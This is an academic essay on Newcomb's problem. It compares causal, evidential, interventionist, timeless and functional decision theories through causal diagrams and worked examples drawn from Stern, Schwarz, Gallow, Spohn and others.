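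Two-boxers don't have to believe in independent freedom, which combines two claims: that the choice is uncorrelated with the past, and that the past would have been the same if the choice had been different. CDT requires only the second claim. Fourny argues that the first implies the second, because if every combination of choice and forecast is possible, the nearest world with a different choice has the same forecast. But the second can be true without the first. A barometer's needle is strongly correlated with the weather, yet the weather would have been the same if somebody had pushed the needle. The proof that the accuracies sum to 1 refutes only the first claim.

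## Treating one's own choice as an intervention

A follower of CDT compares one-boxing and two-boxing as if something outside her had set her choice. In "Conditioning and Intervening" (1994), Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested that she differs from a follower of EDT only in treating her choice this way. If they were right, the dispute over Newcomb's problem would be about what kind of event a choice is, rather than which of two rules of rational choice to follow.

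### Meek and Glymour's proposal

Meek and Glymour propose that everyone should use the EDT formula, but that the two camps put different events into it. A follower of EDT asks what to expect given that she one-boxes, while a follower of CDT asks what to expect given that she *intervenes* to one-box. In a passage quoted in Stern's *The Chances of Choices*, they trace the camps' different recommendations to a disagreement "about whether an action is an intervention".

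The philosopher Reuben Stern has discussed this idea in several papers. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern (2026) values the idea because it reconciles two-boxing with the truism that you should choose whatever you expect to leave you better off. Two-boxers seem to reject the truism when they admit that one-boxers usually go home richer. On Meek and Glymour's account, a two-boxer can accept it, because she expects *intervening* to two-box to leave her better off than *intervening* to one-box.

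To represent this, we add an exogenous node to the common-cause diagram, with an arrow to the choice:

forecast ← earlier state of the chooser → choice ← intervention

The rest of the diagram stays the same. The new node has three values. One makes her take only the opaque box and another makes her take both, whatever her earlier state was. With the third, no intervention occurs, and her earlier state produces the choice as usual.

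The intervention is not evidence about the forecast. According to the main axiom of causal modelling, the causal Markov condition, two variables in a complete diagram can be correlated only if one affects the other, they have a common cause, or somebody has already learned about an effect they share. The intervention has no causes and doesn't affect the forecast. The only effect they share is the payout, which the chooser hasn't seen yet. So her probability p that the million is there stays the same whichever intervention she supposes, and the EDT formula now gives the CDT answer.

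The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws a similar distinction in *Causality*. He calls behaviour seen from outside an *act*. It results from the agent's beliefs, dispositions and circumstances, so other people can predict it and use it as evidence. An *action* is an option as the agent sees it while deliberating, and it is not yet evidence of anything. On this view, Newcomb's predictor forecasts an act, while the chooser compares actions.

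Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y if something sets a variable to x. Stern points out that this isn't a conditional probability, despite the vertical bar. We calculate it by changing the model, whereas Meek and Glymour add an event to the model and condition on it. In Newcomb's problem the two methods give the same figures. But a chooser can condition in the ordinary way only on something she thinks might happen, and she may doubt that she will intervene.

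### A chooser who doubts that she intervenes

She has good reason to doubt that she is intervening. If she were, the predictor could only guess what she would do, yet she knows how often it has been right about people like her. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, describes three choosers who should be certain that they are not intervening. One faces a perfect predictor, another faces one that is right 95% of the time and errs purely by chance, so that nobody could exploit its errors, and the third faces one that errs only when the air pressure fluctuates, which she can't control. Stern thought at the time that all three should follow EDT and take one box.

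If she is merely unsure whether she is intervening, she might average the two calculations. Let C be her probability that she is intervening, and suppose the predictor is otherwise 95% accurate:

- One-boxing: C × (p × $1,000,000) + (1 − C) × $950,000
- Two-boxing: C × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000) + (1 − C) × $51,000

On this rule, two-boxing is better only if C × $1,000 exceeds (1 − C) × $899,000, which requires C to be greater than 899/900. A two-boxer therefore has to be about 99.9% sure that her choice is an intervention.

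Stern rejected the averaging rule because it treats every way of failing to intervene alike. His example is Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but Moriah knows that her plan to colour her skin has nothing to do with her iron levels. She suspects the plan comes from a weird obsession with Halloween, an obsession that also gets children ostracised at school. So she may not be intervening, but colouring her skin would not be evidence that she will be tired. Under the averaging rule, the risk of fatigue still counts against the costume.

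A better rule would take account of *which* causes might be producing her choice. Stern's "Diagnosing Newcomb's Problem with Causal Graphs" (2018) therefore gives up EDT in favor of "Generalized Interventionist Decision Theory". For Newcomb's problem, this presumably means asking whether the predictor examined the causes that are now producing her choice.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern gives two-boxers a bolder reply. They can say that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, even if the chooser is almost certain that she isn't intervening, she should ignore that possibility and "choose only for your intervening self".

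This makes her doubts irrelevant, but it seems hard to justify. Someone who suspects she is dreaming can sensibly plan as if she were awake, because nothing she does in a dream matters. But a chooser whose decision has causes still leaves with real money. If she cares about the money, she needs a reason to ignore the situation she is almost certainly in, and saying that her choice there isn't "genuine" doesn't give her one. A compatibilist would also deny that causes make the choice less genuine.

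### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, argues that an intervention in the technical sense may not be available to the chooser. Suppose her earlier state settles her choice, and the predictor sometimes errs only because it can't examine that state perfectly. Then nothing independent of her earlier state can set the choice. But she still has a decision to make, as a robot would. Schwarz notes that many people study decision theory in order to program artificial agents, and almost nobody thinks such agents make uncaused choices.

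Even where interventions exist, they may be the wrong events to evaluate. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in people's muscles occasionally make them take one box. These fluctuations count as interventions because they fix the act and have nothing to do with the forecast. But the chooser doesn't control them, and they don't respond to what she wants. Conditioning on them gives the figures that a follower of CDT expects, but it is a strange way to find out what the chooser should decide.

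His last objection develops a point that Stern had made in 2017. Even if choosers can intervene, the intervention may still be evidence about things it doesn't affect. Suppose, as in the illustration of the tickle defence, that smoking is harmless and only shares a cause with cancer, but that people can intervene to smoke regardless of that cause. You are unsure about the chances. On one hypothesis, 90% of people intervene to smoke and 90% get cancer. On the other, both figures are 10%. You consider the hypotheses equally likely, and on each of them intervening is unrelated to cancer. With 100 imaginary people for each hypothesis, the figures are:

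| | Cancer among those who intervene to smoke | Cancer among the others |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 |
| Second hypothesis | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Both together | 82 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

Within each hypothesis, the cancer rate is the same for both groups. But most of the people who intervene fall under the first hypothesis, so if you intervene to smoke, your probability of cancer should rise from 50% to 82%. Someone who puts interventions into the EDT formula would then avoid smoking because of a correlation unrelated to smoking's effects, which is the advice CDT's followers wanted to escape.

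#### Stern's conditions on the chances

Stern agrees that the causal Markov condition restricts objective chances, not an uncertain person's degrees of confidence. But he can restore the result by assuming that every hypothesis gives the intervention the same chance, because intervening is then no longer evidence for one hypothesis over another. In the example, suppose 50 of every 100 people intervene under each hypothesis. Under the first, 45 of those 50 get cancer, and so do 45 of the other 50. Under the second, 5 of the 50 people in each group get cancer. Combining the two hypotheses gives a cancer rate of 50% whether or not people intervene.

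He proposes two conditions on genuine choice that would guarantee this:

- **Chance transparency:** the chooser is certain what chance she has of taking each option.
- **Chance indifference:** every option has the same chance.

Both conditions seem too demanding. Someone who is torn over Newcomb's problem rarely knows her exact chance of one-boxing. A mother deciding whether to feed a hungry baby is surely making a choice, even though her chance of refusing isn't 50%. Stern admits that chance indifference may be naive. He adds that rejecting these conditions could begin a new argument against CDT, but that would follow only if CDT needed interventions.

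#### Doing without interventions

Schwarz thinks it doesn't. He goes back to an older formula from Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, which weights each hypothesis about what an act would bring about by the chooser's present confidence in it. In symbols, with K for a hypothesis, O for an outcome, Cr for her confidence and V for value:

EU(A) = Σ_K Cr(K) × Σ_O Cr(O | A and K) × V(O)

The weights Cr(K) don't change with the act, so it doesn't matter which hypothesis the act is evidence for. In the smoking example, each hypothesis keeps its weight of one half, and the probability of cancer is 50% with or without smoking. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty, so the formula gives the usual argument for two-boxing. A is the ordinary act of taking one box or two, and it can have any number of causes.

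Stern's 2017 theory also averaged over hypotheses in this way, but it still treated the acts as interventions. Schwarz argued that once we average, the interventions are redundant. In a follow-up post, *IDT again*, however, he reports that Stern had persuaded him that the two hypotheses don't fit standard causal models. If a model makes it certain that the box is empty, the contents no longer vary with the forecast, and causal models standardly leave out arrows that make no difference. If a single model covers both possibilities, ordinary one-boxing is again correlated with the million. The only way to avoid this is to treat the decision as an intervention, which the chooser has good reason not to believe it is. Schwarz ended up more sceptical about using causal models in decision theory at all.

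This is a problem for anyone who wants the hypotheses to be orthodox causal models, but it doesn't seem to affect Lewis's calculation. The chooser can ask what each act would get her if the box is full and if it is empty, without drawing a causal diagram.

### Evidence about the outcome

Meek and Glymour's proposal faces another difficulty if the chooser already knows something about the result of her choice. Such cases, though absent from Nozick's story, are a good test of whether conditioning on interventions always leads to the same choice as CDT. Stern (2021), in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, calls these choices "exotic" and credits Nevin Climenhaga with the following example.

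A burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random tonight, break down the front door if necessary, and steal everything he can. An infallible crystal ball shows you that your door will be down tomorrow morning. Should you kick it down yourself, even though that would hurt your foot a little?

Suppose that only you or the burglar would knock the door down. If you leave it alone, you can be certain he is coming to your house. If you kick it down, his visit is no longer needed to explain the broken door, and the probability of a burglary falls to 1 in 1,000. But your kick has no influence on which house he picks, so a follower of CDT will leave the door alone to avoid hurting her foot.

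Calling the kick an intervention doesn't lead to this advice. The kick and the burglar are both causes of the broken door, and you already know about the broken door, so the causal Markov condition allows the kick and the burglar to be correlated. Someone who conditions on intervening will therefore kick the door down.

Stern treats the broken door as the result of an intervention too. While deliberating, you suppose that something unconnected with either you or the burglar will bring it down. Your kick is then no evidence about the burglar, so you have no reason to hurt your foot. Stern asks you only to set the other possibilities aside while you choose, not to believe that they are false, because he thinks a genuine choice must be independent of whatever you already know. This recovers the CDT advice, but you have to deliberate as if your door will fall for a reason you don't consider likely.

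#### Hitchcock and the sticker

In "Conditioning, Intervening, and Decision" (2016), Christopher Hitchcock suggested treating such evidence differently. On his approach, the chooser should first suppose that she intervenes, and only then take account of what she knows about the future. Gallow argues in "Decision and foreknowledge" (2022) that this approach misleads followers of CDT.

In his example, Santa has left two gifts, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You can put a sticker on either gift, but the sticker has no effect on who gets what. An oracle who sees the future tells you that the gift you put the sticker on will contain the toy.

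On Hitchcock's rule, you first suppose that you put the sticker on your own gift, which leaves open whether Santa gave you the toy or the coal. Then you add the oracle's news, which rules out the coal. If you instead suppose that you put the sticker on your sister's gift, the news rules out the toy. So if you want the toy, you must put the sticker on your own gift.

In the CDT calculation that Gallow defends, you first take account of the news. Either the toy is yours and you will put the sticker on your gift, or it is your sister's and you will put the sticker on hers. Then you ask what each act would achieve in each case. Moving the sticker wouldn't move the toy, so it doesn't matter which gift you put the sticker on.

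Gallow imagines that your sister has to pay $90 to put the sticker on her gift, and that you can see inside both gifts. Whatever you see, she seems to be wasting her money if she pays. This is the same kind of argument as Nozick's about the friend who can see into the opaque box, and it should persuade the same people. A follower of CDT has no reason to adopt Hitchcock's rule, while a follower of EDT will probably welcome it.

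Gallow also warns against treating what you know will happen as if it would happen *whatever you did*. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle reveals that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you may as well smoke. Gallow adds that nothing except smoking is likely to blacken your lungs. So if you smoke, the oracle was right only because you smoked, and you would have stayed healthy if you hadn't.

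This seems right, and the smoker's mistake is the reverse of the one two-boxers see in one-boxing. The smoker controls the state of her lungs but forgets that she does, whereas two-boxers think the one-boxer controls only her *evidence* about the million and mistakes this for control over the million. Gallow concludes that foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT. The crystal ball is a problem, though, for anyone who hoped to get CDT's advice from the EDT formula.

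### The past and the laws under determinism

If determinism is true, the state of the world in the distant past and the laws of nature together imply everything anyone does, so real interventions on our choices never happen. Determinism causes trouble even for a follower of CDT who doesn't rely on interventions, because she still needs to know what would have happened if she had acted differently. Suppose she takes both boxes. If she had taken one, either the distant past would have been different or one of the laws would have failed.

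If the past would have been different, the forecast might have been too, and perhaps she would have found the million. The case for two-boxing depends on ruling this out.

Lewis ruled it out by letting a law fail. According to the ranking he published in 1979, which Stern quotes, we should imagine the situation most like ours, which means first avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws, and then keeping as much of history as possible exactly the same. Avoiding small, local violations matters less. So we should imagine a world whose history matches ours until just before the choice, when a small "miracle" occurs. Perhaps a few neurons fire differently, and she takes one box. The forecast was made before the miracle, so it stays the same and the box is still empty.

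In "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), Lewis argued that this doesn't mean she can break the laws of nature. On his view, she is able to do something such that, if she did it, a law would be broken, but her act would not itself break the law or cause anything else to do so, because the miracle would happen before she acted. Lewis found only the power to break a law incredible, and choosing between boxes doesn't require that power.

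#### Ahmed's bets

Arif Ahmed has used bets on the laws and on the past to argue against CDT. In a simple bet on the laws, you are certain that nothing ever violates them, somebody offers you a bet that something does, and you expect to refuse. On Lewis's account, if you had accepted, a miracle would have occurred and you would have won. CDT therefore favours accepting while you expect to refuse, even though you are certain that everyone who accepts such a bet loses.

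In Ahmed's "Betting on the Past", you have to take one of two bets on the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause you to take Bet 2.

| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| You take Bet 1 | You win $10 | You lose $1 |
| You take Bet 2 | You win $1 | You lose $10 |

Given determinism, anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1 and anyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1. But nobody can affect the past, and Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 whatever the past was like. A follower of CDT who holds the past fixed will therefore take Bet 1, knowing that she will lose a dollar.

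This case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, except that the past takes the predictor's place. Someone who would take both boxes even then could likewise accept Bet 1, but that position is much more uncomfortable. The $9 advantage depends on comparing real outcomes with two that she is certain can't occur, and she can't blame the loss on somebody who rewards irrational people. For anyone who is sure of determinism, Ahmed's case seems to be a stronger objection to CDT than the original problem.

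#### Gallow's attempt to keep both

In "Causal Counterfactuals Without Miracles or Backtracking" (2023), Gallow tries to avoid choosing between the past and the laws. Another of Schwarz's posts, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, sets out how the account works:

1. Take a causal model with only two variables, your choice and whether anything violates the laws. Neither affects the other. If we change the choice, the laws still hold.
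2. Take another model with your choice and the initial conditions of the universe. Again, neither affects the other. If we change the choice, the initial conditions stay the same.
3. No model can contain all three. Gallow requires that the variables in a model be able to take any combination of values, but if the initial conditions are the same and the laws hold, the choice can't be different.

So if you had chosen differently, the laws would have held, and if you had chosen differently, the past would have been the same. But Gallow denies that we can combine these to say that *both* would have been true. His restriction on variables avoids the contradiction, and some such rule is needed anyway, because without one, playing poker would count as a cause of playing cards.

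One of Schwarz's eleven objections is that, on Lewis's picture, a miracle would have occurred if you had chosen differently, so there should be an arrow from the choice to the miracle. To avoid this, Gallow has to say that some of the closest worlds to ours in which you choose as you actually do contain miracles. Schwarz finds this hard to motivate, because no world is more similar to ours than our own.

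For another objection, suppose you are confident that the laws hold and that the initial conditions were C. You should accept a deal that pays $1 if the laws hold and costs you $1 if they don't, and a similar deal about C. Now suppose you are offered a single deal that pays $2 if you are right about both, $1 if you are right about one and nothing if you are wrong about both. This deal is never worse than the other two combined, yet on Gallow's account it is unclear whether to accept it, because no model covers the situation.

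Gallow replied under the post that two bets can each be worth taking when a bet on both together is not. You might pay 50 cents to win $1 if a coin doesn't land heads, or 50 cents to win $1 if it doesn't land tails, but you wouldn't bet that it will do neither. This is true, but Schwarz's deal can pay without both parts being true. It is easy to value the equivalent deal on the coin, which would pay $1 however the coin landed. Gallow said he was still undecided about whether the two claims can be joined, and that building models with overlapping variables would be worthwhile.

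Even if the account succeeds, it doesn't obviously help with the slip of paper. If taking Bet 1 would have left the past as it was, Bet 1 still looks $9 better, and the chooser still loses a dollar. Gallow might say that the proposition on the slip isn't independent of the choice, so no model can contain both, but then a follower of CDT has no advice.

### An uncaused choice or a way of calculating

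None of this shows that followers of CDT have to believe in uncaused choices. Meek and Glymour's version of the theory is another matter. Stern notes that they treat the chooser as certain that no intervention will occur, and the two interventions as merely hypothetical. But the standard definition of conditional probability doesn't apply to an event with probability zero, so the chooser is now asking what *would* be likely if something set her choice, rather than what is likely given what she does. Followers of CDT were asking the former question all along, and Pearl's do(x) expresses it in a different notation.

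If she thinks instead that she might really intervene, she can use the EDT formula as it stands. But then she has to believe that some of her choices may have no causes among the things the predictor examined, and the predictor's record is evidence against this. So Meek and Glymour's proposal either restates CDT or depends on a claim about free will that most two-boxers don't need and, given the predictor's record, have reason to doubt.

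To apply CDT, a chooser needs only to calculate what each act would bring her, holding the contents of the box fixed. She can do this even if she is certain that her past has settled which act she will choose, just as an engineer can work out what would happen to a bridge if a cable snapped without supposing that cables ever snap for no reason. Determinism affects the result only when money depends on what else would have had to be different for her to choose otherwise, as in Ahmed's bets.

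That answers the charge that two-boxers must think their choices are uncaused, but it also means the dispute can't be turned into one about the nature of choice, as Meek and Glymour hoped. A one-boxer can agree that the choice has causes, accept every arrow in the diagram and get the same result when she holds the contents fixed, yet still deny that this calculation should guide her.

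## Placing the decision before the prediction

Suppose a woman hears about Newcomb's problem a week before the predictor examines her. If she can make up her mind now and stick to it, she should decide to take one box, even if she follows CDT. The predictor will detect her decision, so deciding to one-box will cause the predictor to put the million in the opaque box.

Some philosophers and AI researchers think the ordinary problem has this structure too, even for someone already sitting in front of the boxes. In their diagrams, the agent chooses something upstream of both the forecast and the act. If we imagine her choosing differently, the forecast changes as well, so the predictor stays accurate. These writers disagree about whether what she chooses is a mental state, a rule or the result of a computation.

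### Separating the decision from the act

Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing for more than twenty years before he decided that complaining that the game rewards irrationality was self-pitying. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box.

His argument depends on separating two things that most authors treat as one. The act is picking up one box or two. The decision is the whole mental state, including beliefs and desires, that ends in an intention and causes the act. The decision may have other effects as well. In Spohn's version of the toxin puzzle, a scientist pays you $10,000 if a brain scanner finds by midnight that you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow. If you really decide before midnight, the diagram is:

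scanner reading ← decision → drinking

Deciding to drink causes you to get $10,000 and a few hours of sickness, while deciding not to drink gets you nothing. CDT therefore favours deciding to drink. Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in the same way:

forecast ← decision → act

The rest of the diagram stays the same, and the forecast still determines the contents of the opaque box. Suppose the forecast matches the decision with probability R, and the chooser always does what she has decided to do. Each decision then has the same expected payout as under EDT. Because the forecast is here an effect of the decision, a follower of CDT can use these figures too, and she should decide to one-box if R exceeds 0.5005.

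Ellery Eells, who developed the tickle defence, had also given the decision its own node, but he put the common cause further back:

forecast ← earlier state → decision → act

On this diagram the decision doesn't affect the prediction, and CDT still favours two-boxing. Spohn illustrates the difference with smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, giving up the desire won't protect you. But if the desire itself causes cancer, other than through smoking, you would be better off without it. We therefore need to know whether the predictor responds to the decision or to something that causes the decision.

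Spohn also wants the simpler diagram, without a decision node, to recommend one-boxing. When we remove a common cause from a diagram, we have to add an arrow between its effects to record their correlation. Spohn's general rule is to draw this arrow from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the forecast to the act. But a follower of CDT cuts the arrows into her act, so the correlation would disappear. He therefore makes an exception and draws the arrow from the act to the forecast. He insists that this arrow is only a trace of the missing decision node and does not represent backward causation.

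Spohn defends the exception by arguing that timing should make no difference. Without the exception, the act would stay connected to effects of the decision that come after the act, but not to those that come before. This is a fair complaint, but a two-boxer could answer it by ignoring both kinds of effect. Suppose that deciding to tell a lie makes a man blush, whether or not he goes on to tell it. The blush is then an effect of the decision and not of the lie, even if it comes after the lie, so we should count it only when we ask what the decision would cause. Spohn's exception therefore assumes that the chooser is evaluating her decision and not her act, which two-boxers dispute.

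### Circuits and computations

In *Decision theory*, Salamon (2009) describes three places where an agent might put its choice. In each case, the agent compares its options by imagining an intervention on one node.

| What the agent sets | What changes along with it | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Its act | Only the effects of the act | Take both boxes |
| Its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions | The act, and any forecast by someone who examined the circuitry | Take one box |
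| The output of its algorithm | The act, any accurate forecast of the algorithm's output, and the acts of anything else that runs the algorithm | Take one box |

If the forecast matches the node with probability R, the last two agents make the same calculation as Spohn's chooser. These two can disagree when the predictor hasn't examined the agent. Suppose a factory makes two identical robots, and the predictor watches the first in a rehearsal to forecast what the second will do. An agent that sets its circuitry would take both boxes, because changing the second robot's circuitry would not affect the first. An agent that sets its algorithm's output would take one box, because it would suppose that both robots change together.

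Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, argues that a causal diagram sometimes needs a node for an algorithm's output. Such a node is strange because the output has no location or date. Suppose a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both, but you haven't done the multiplication. Someone tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, so you give each a probability of 50%.

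If the two displays were independent, there would be a 25% chance of seeing 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune. But you should be almost certain they will match. You already know everything relevant about the calculators' physical condition, so their coming from the same factory can't explain the remaining correlation. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the answer, with an arrow to each display, though he doesn't claim that numbers act on calculators. The node represents your uncertainty about a piece of arithmetic, which affects your expectations in the same way as uncertainty about a common cause.

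In timeless decision theory, the agent treats her own decision as the output of such a computation:

forecast ← output of the agent's reasoning → act

To evaluate one-boxing, the agent supposes that the output is "one box", which changes both the forecast and the act. The expected payouts again match EDT's, but the two theories can disagree when something other than the agent's reasoning produces the correlation.

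Yudkowsky's example is a gene that causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people chew gum, although gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Someone who thinks she has an even chance of carrying the gene would put her risk of death at 48.5% if she chewed gum and 55% if she didn't. The output of her reasoning doesn't affect which genes she has, so timeless decision theory recommends chewing gum, as CDT does.

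This gives one-boxers an answer to Nozick's challenge about Joe, the man choosing a career. The predictor responds to the chooser's reasoning, but nothing about Joe's reasoning could have affected who his father was. Yudkowsky supports the distinction by arguing that a follower of CDT would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examined her, but would have no reason to bind herself to avoiding gum. Two-boxers who call the cases structurally identical overlook this difference. But it shows only that committing early can have useful effects, which most two-boxers already accept.

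Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed this approach into functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, you should choose how you want every instance of your decision function to behave. In both theories, it is hard to explain what it means to suppose that a computation has a different output. The product of 678 and 987 is 669,186, and it could not have been 669,168. Similarly, if an agent's reasoning leads to two-boxing, then to consider one-boxing she has to suppose that a mathematical truth is false and decide what else would change.

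It seems clear that an exact simulation of her would change too, but much less clear whether a rough model that usually agrees with her would. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) conclude that we can't yet say, even in principle, how followers of FDT could find out what they need to know.

### A node for the agent's rule

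A mechanised causal graph gives each ordinary variable a second node, called its mechanism, which fixes how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule, which says what she will do given whatever she observes. For Newcomb's problem, the graph is:

decision rule → act → payout

decision rule → mechanism of the forecast → forecast → payout

The rule takes over the role of the earlier state in the usual diagram, since it explains why the forecast and the act are correlated. MacDermott and colleagues can then distinguish the theories by which node each one uses, and whether the agent sets that node or treats it as evidence. Let D be the act, D̃ the decision rule, and O what the agent has observed:

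- **EDT:** choose the act with the highest E(U | D = d, O).
- **CDT:** choose the act with the highest E(U | do(D = d), O).
- **FDT:** choose the rule with the highest E(U | do(D̃ = d̃)).

A follower of EDT treats her act as evidence about her rule, and so about the forecast. A follower of CDT cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so she doesn't treat her act as evidence about the forecast. A follower of FDT sets the rule, which changes both her act and the forecast.

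The formula for FDT also leaves out what the agent has observed. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if it evaluates whole rules without taking account of observations. An evidential, causal or functional theory can each be updateless or not, which gives them six theories. The table shows what each recommends in three problems. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take just that box on finding it full. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the other player is a twin with identical source code.

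| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Take one | Take both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Take both | Take both | Defect |
| FDT, taking account of observations | Take one | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Take one | Take one | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Take one | Take one | Defect |
| FDT | Take one | Take one | Cooperate |

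The row for updateless CDT is especially relevant to Spohn's argument. This theory considers only ordinary physical effects, but it recommends one-boxing because it evaluates rules, and the predictor responds to the agent's rule. It recommends defecting against the twin because changing one player's rule has no physical effect on the other's. So a one-boxer doesn't need logical causes in Newcomb's problem if she has a reason to evaluate rules instead of acts, but the classification doesn't provide that reason.

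Another advantage of the proposal is that we could test it by experiment. To learn what CDT needs to know, we could randomly assign people acts that the predictor couldn't foresee. For updateless CDT, we would assign *rules* at random, presumably before the predictor examined anybody. If the predictor can detect the rules, it will be accurate in the second experiment but not in the first.

#### When a problem is well defined

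Mechanised graphs also show why a defiant chooser breaks some versions of the transparent-box problem. The arrows form a loop if the forecast depends on what the agent will do and her action depends on the forecast she sees.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by requiring accurate forecasts to depend on the agent's rule and not on her act. The rule affects the forecast, the rule and the forecast together affect the act, and the act affects neither. The transparent version in the table meets this requirement because the predictor forecasts only what she would do under her rule if she found the box full.

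This is a better solution than banning defiant choosers, because it allows the agent to have any rule. But it guarantees only that the story is consistent, not that a predictor could discover the agent's rule.

### A link that is not a cause

Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, replies to Spohn with a diagram that he considers closer to Nozick's story. The choice comes after the forecast, as in Nozick's version, and the causal arrows are the ordinary ones. Poellinger adds a non-causal link between the choice and the forecast, an "epistemic contour", which represents the chooser's knowledge that the two match.

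This link has no direction, and setting the choice does not remove it. If the chooser supposes that something makes her take one box, she can still infer that the predictor probably forecast one-boxing. The expected payouts are again the same as for EDT, so she takes one box if R exceeds 0.5005.

Poellinger doesn't have to say that the chooser decided before she knew about the boxes. But he needs a reason why the correlation between the forecast and the choice should survive an intervention when the one between a barometer and a storm does not. He could say that the forecast is *about* the choice, whereas a barometer reading isn't about anything. Nozick thought it relevant that the explanation of what is in the box refers to the chooser's act.

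Being about something doesn't seem to be enough, though. Yesterday's newspaper may have accurately forecast today's weather, but seeding the clouds this morning to make it rain doesn't change that forecast. A follower of CDT will say the same about the prediction of her choice. Unless Poellinger can explain the difference, his link only records that the chooser should reason as EDT recommends.

### What the predictor responds to

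Sjölander imagines a government that could decide, perhaps through education, which decision theory everybody follows, and asks which theory would make people richest if they all faced Newcomb's problem. This question makes the disagreement easier to assess.

The answer depends on whether a person's decision theory affects the forecast about her. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast if people follow CDT instead of EDT. Sjölander assumes that people's beliefs about the problem are correct and that the predictor is accurate enough for followers of EDT to one-box. If everyone switches from EDT to CDT, each person gains the $1,000 in the transparent box but loses Δ × $1,000,000 on average. CDT therefore does better if Δ is below 0.001. If Δ is 0.01, followers of EDT are $9,000 better off on average.

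A predictor might detect someone's decision theory from her eye movements, body language or brain activity, in which case Δ could be large. But if the predictor relies on facts that her decision theory can't affect, Δ is zero, even if the predictor is quite accurate. Suppose one of Neal's predictors used only height and birthplace, and was right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. Teaching people EDT would not change their height or birthplace, so the forecasts would stay the same and everybody would lose $1,000 by one-boxing.

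All the diagrams that put the choice before the prediction are seriously limited, because they suit a predictor that scans or simulates the chooser, while the predictors we could most easily build would use facts about her that none of her decisions affected. For those predictors, Eells's diagram is the right one, and Spohn's argument gives a follower of CDT no reason to take one box. Followers of FDT would have to say whether the predictor's statistics, which come from other people's choices, depend on the same computation as their own choice, and they have no method for working this out.

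Sjölander's test also compares theories rather than acts. It determines which theory the government should teach, but a two-boxer can agree with that policy and still think that someone who now faces the boxes should take both.

### Reconsidering after the forecast

Neal objects to placing the decision before the forecast, since people can reconsider afterwards. In Nozick's problem, the chooser has ample time to think once the boxes are filled, and she may not have heard of the problem before then. If she makes up her mind then, her decision can't have caused the forecast.

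Spohn anticipates this objection and makes two replies. One is that having really decided includes refusing to reconsider. A woman may sincerely promise to marry someone and decide against it two weeks later. An onlooker can say that she made two decisions, but she couldn't have expected the second while making the first, because that would have meant admitting that she hadn't really decided.

This is a plausible account of what it is to have an intention, but it concerns what someone can expect when she first decides. The chooser in front of the boxes doesn't have to foresee another decision, because she can make one. She may also have no earlier decision to reconsider.

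Spohn's other reply is that she may have been committed all along and discover this by deliberating. Just as you believed that there were no polar bears in Africa before anybody asked you, a rational person might already be committed to one-boxing without having considered it. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

Spohn's own history illustrates the difficulty, because he defended two-boxing for more than twenty years before he came to favor one-boxing. If a predictor had examined him during those years, it would presumably have left the opaque box empty. If he had then changed his mind before choosing, he would have taken only the empty box and left $1,000 behind. To save the account, he would have to say either that he had been a one-boxer all along without noticing, or that the predictor would have foreseen his change of mind.

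Viger and colleagues take the second approach. They propose that the decision is a process that begins before the prediction and ends with the act, and they compare it to a golf swing. A golfer has to follow through properly to hit a good shot, even though the ball has already left the club by then, because a swing that will end badly is already different at the start. An injured golfer who plans to protect her shoulder by stopping just after she hits the ball will hit bad shots. They argue that someone who plans to switch to two boxes at the last minute will likewise show signs of this beforehand, and that the predictor will notice.

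Suppose 10 people resolve to take one box and then change their minds, and the predictor foresees nine of the changes. Those nine get $1,000 each and the tenth gets $1,001,000, for an average of $101,000. People who keep to their resolution, and whom the predictor reads correctly, get $1,000,000. So a disposition to switch costs $899,000 on average. But each of the nine would have got nothing if she had kept to her resolution, since her box was already empty.

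The golf analogy has the same limitation. Catching the club just after it hit the ball would protect the golfer's shoulder, and the ball would fly just as far. The follow-through is a sign of a good swing but has no effect on the ball. Viger and colleagues have good reason to say that a plan to switch is usually detectable, but this doesn't make the forecast an effect of the later choice.

Some one-boxers argue that the chooser cannot reconsider once a perfect predictor has examined her. On their view, her final act only carries out a decision she made the last time she thought about problems like this before the examination. Any advice should therefore go to her earlier self, and both one-boxers and two-boxers would tell that person to become a one-boxer.

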